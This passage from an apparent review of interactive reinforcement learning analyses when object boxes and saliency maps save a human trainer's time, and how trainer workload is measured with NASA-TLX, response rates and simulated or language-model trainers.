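| 10% | 0.6 s | 38% | 4% longer |
| 25% | 1.2 s | 55% | 43% longer |
| All | 4.2 s | 81% | 3.4 times as long |

With these numbers, explanations stop saving time once the trainer has to draw a box for more than about one judgment in twelve. The learning algorithm is the same in every row, so whether the trainer saves or loses time depends only on the detector.

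The tracker can make up for a poor detector. If it follows a hand-drawn box through the next ten judgments, the trainer draws only a tenth as many boxes. Even a detector that never recognizes the important object would then take 0.6 seconds of the trainer's time per judgment, as in the third row. This works best when objects stay on the screen for a while. In a game where new enemies keep appearing, the trainer would have to draw a new box for each one.

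The table assumes that the trainer notices every missing box. Overlooking one adds no time at first, but EXPAND then blurs the unboxed object and trains the agent to ignore it. A detector that can't recognize one kind of object will miss it in every replay, and the trainer may need many more judgments to undo this training. A trainer who checks less carefully to save time is therefore likely to increase $N'$.

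To catch such errors, the trainers in the Enduro trial could step through the replay one image at a time and clear all the boxes in an image. However, Guan and colleagues didn't report how often the detector missed an object or test how much this slows learning.

### Reading a map produces no data

A saliency map, unlike a box, helps the agent only if it changes the trainer's feedback. If the trainer looks at the map for two seconds and then presses the key they would have pressed anyway, the agent gets the same feedback, but two seconds later.

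The formula for the information in a yes-or-no answer gives a rough estimate of how much the map must improve judgments to repay the time spent reading it. A trainer who is right 80 percent of the time provides 0.28 bits per judgment. If the map raises this to 85 percent, each judgment provides 0.39 bits, or 40 percent more. A trainer who needs 1 second per judgment would then break even if reading the map added 0.4 seconds.

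A two-second look at the map would be worthwhile only if each judgment then carried three times as much information, which would require an accuracy of about 97.5 percent. These figures are only a guide, because they assume that the trainer's errors are independent and that the agent uses all the information. If the map leads the trainer to accept bad actions, accuracy falls and the reading time is also wasted.

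Maps may be more useful if the trainer consults them only occasionally. Looking at a few maps for one minute takes about 3 percent of a half-hour session. The maps could justify that minute by leading the trainer to watch for a kind of scene they would otherwise have ignored, even if no judgment changes while a map is on the screen.

### Costs before the first judgment

Explanations also have fixed costs. Someone has to build the interface and teach the trainer to use it. If $F$ is the extra time this takes compared with plain judging, the condition becomes

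$$F + N'(t+e) < Nt$$

At the pace of the Enduro trial, a 35 percent reduction in judgments would save about 7 minutes of a half-hour session. If learning to mark objects takes an extra 10 minutes, the trainer saves time overall only with the second agent. If a programmer spends 40 hours adapting the detector to a new game, recovering that time would take about 350 sessions. Building such an interface for a single agent is therefore hard to justify, unless the specialist's time is worth far more than the programmer's or environment samples are very expensive.

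Published training times often leave out the time spent preparing trainers. Guan and colleagues briefed their trainers on the interface before the half hour began. Bignold and colleagues gave each trainer a five-minute introduction even for a task as simple as Mountain Car. Koppol and colleagues had participants read instructions, see an example of a good response and practise before each type of task, which had only five questions. Trainers also need some instruction to give judgments alone, so only the extra instruction time for explanations belongs in $F$.

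When a feedback model takes over from the trainer after a few minutes, as in GUIDE, the trainer has little time left to save. This makes it harder for explanations to make up for the fixed amount of time they require.

### Measuring effort

Two sessions of the same length can differ greatly in how demanding they are. Researchers usually measure this with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire developed at NASA in the 1980s that people fill in after finishing a task. *Synthetic TLX* (Kuo, Morris and colleagues, 2026) describes its six scales, which run from 0 to 100 and cover mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. The original version weighted the scales, but researchers now commonly just add up the scores.

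In *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), participants used NASA-TLX to rate the workload of two ways of teaching a deep reinforcement learning agent. Their task was to stop an enemy drone from reaching an airport. In one round they controlled all the defending drones to provide demonstrations. In the other they watched a trained agent and stepped in only to correct it. Each round took 30 to 40 minutes.

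Trainers found correcting the agent much easier than giving a full demonstration. Their ratings differed significantly on every scale except physical demand, with the largest difference in mental demand (p = 0.0006). If one rating were picked at random from each round, the demonstration would be rated more mentally demanding about 93 percent of the time, counting ties as half. The corrections also taught new agents more effectively than the full demonstrations did.

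But everyone gave demonstrations first, so some of the difference may come from practice. The study also didn't include "good" and "bad" feedback. Of the 30 people who agreed to take part, only 11 provided demonstrations and completed the questionnaire. Drop-out can be a sign of burden, although people also leave for other reasons. It can also make a method look easier than it is, because people who found it too burdensome to continue don't complete the questionnaire.

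Koppol and colleagues' comparison is closer to judging with and without boxes. Participants found selecting the squares of an image harder and more frustrating than giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and ranked it last of the four task types they tried. In a separate test with videos of a lunar lander, another 72 people felt the same about marking the best part of a flight. No agent learned from any of these responses, so the participants never saw whether their extra effort helped. Trainers who can see the agent improve may tolerate more effort.

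These participants also did a second task, pressing a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink. People are expected to react more slowly when the main task takes more of their attention. Yet in the image test, the participants reacted fastest while selecting squares, which they had rated the hardest. Koppol and colleagues suggest that selecting squares took longer and so gave them more chances to respond to the circle. A second task can also add to the load it is meant to measure, and during live training it would compete with the game for the trainer's attention.

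Researchers can also estimate the trainer's mental load from pupil size, heart activity or brain signals, but Kuo and colleagues report no consensus on which of these is most reliable. A simpler method is to record how often and how quickly the trainer responds. Metz and colleagues suggest response times as an indirect measure of mental load, especially if they change during a session. Bignold and colleagues use the share of steps that receive a response instead of the total number of responses, because an agent that learns quickly finishes sooner and gives its trainer fewer opportunities to respond.

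However, the response rate doesn't show why a trainer has stopped giving feedback. In Bignold and colleagues' data, a tired trainer looks the same as one who thinks the agent has learned. Asking trainers for a short effort rating every few minutes would help tell the two apart. Reporting results separately for different kinds of trainer would also help, because in Ghai and colleagues' labelling study, explanations increased the workload only for people with some experience of AI.

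Asking trainers for explanations may wear them out. Bignold and colleagues describe a study by Cakmak and Thomaz in which an agent's constant questions bored and frustrated participants, some of whom said they would "turn their brain off". If repeated requests for boxes lead trainers to accept whatever the detector suggests, the response rate will stay high but the explanations will get worse.

### Why synthetic trainers can't measure burden

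A simulated trainer takes no longer to provide a perfect box than a plain judgment, so its $e$ in the break-even formula is zero unless the experimenter adds a delay. That delay is the experimenter's choice, not a measurement. The same applies to fatigue. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* sets how accurate its simulated trainers are and how often they respond. Such a test can show how an agent copes when its trainer stops responding, but not how soon a person would stop.

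Kuo and colleagues tested whether a language model could predict human workload. They asked 162 people to write an email, order from a mock shopping website or solve a mystery with a chatbot, in a basic version and two harder ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro did the same tasks while role-playing a person, then filled in the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire. Its ratings correlated well with people's (up to 0.834). However, each correlation combines all six scales, so some of the agreement may only reflect obvious differences between the scales, such as the low physical demand of typing.

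Like people, the model always rated the harder versions above the basic one. But for the email and shopping tasks, it ranked the two harder versions in the opposite order from people. So it would probably predict that drawing boxes is harder than pressing a key, but it might be wrong about which of two ways of marking an object is more tiring. Matching its ratings to the human scale also required human ratings.

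Kuo and colleagues propose using such forecasts to improve a design before testing it on people. None of their tasks involved training an agent, and no version took longer than about 11 minutes on average, so we can infer little from the results about how a trainer would feel towards the end of a half-hour session.
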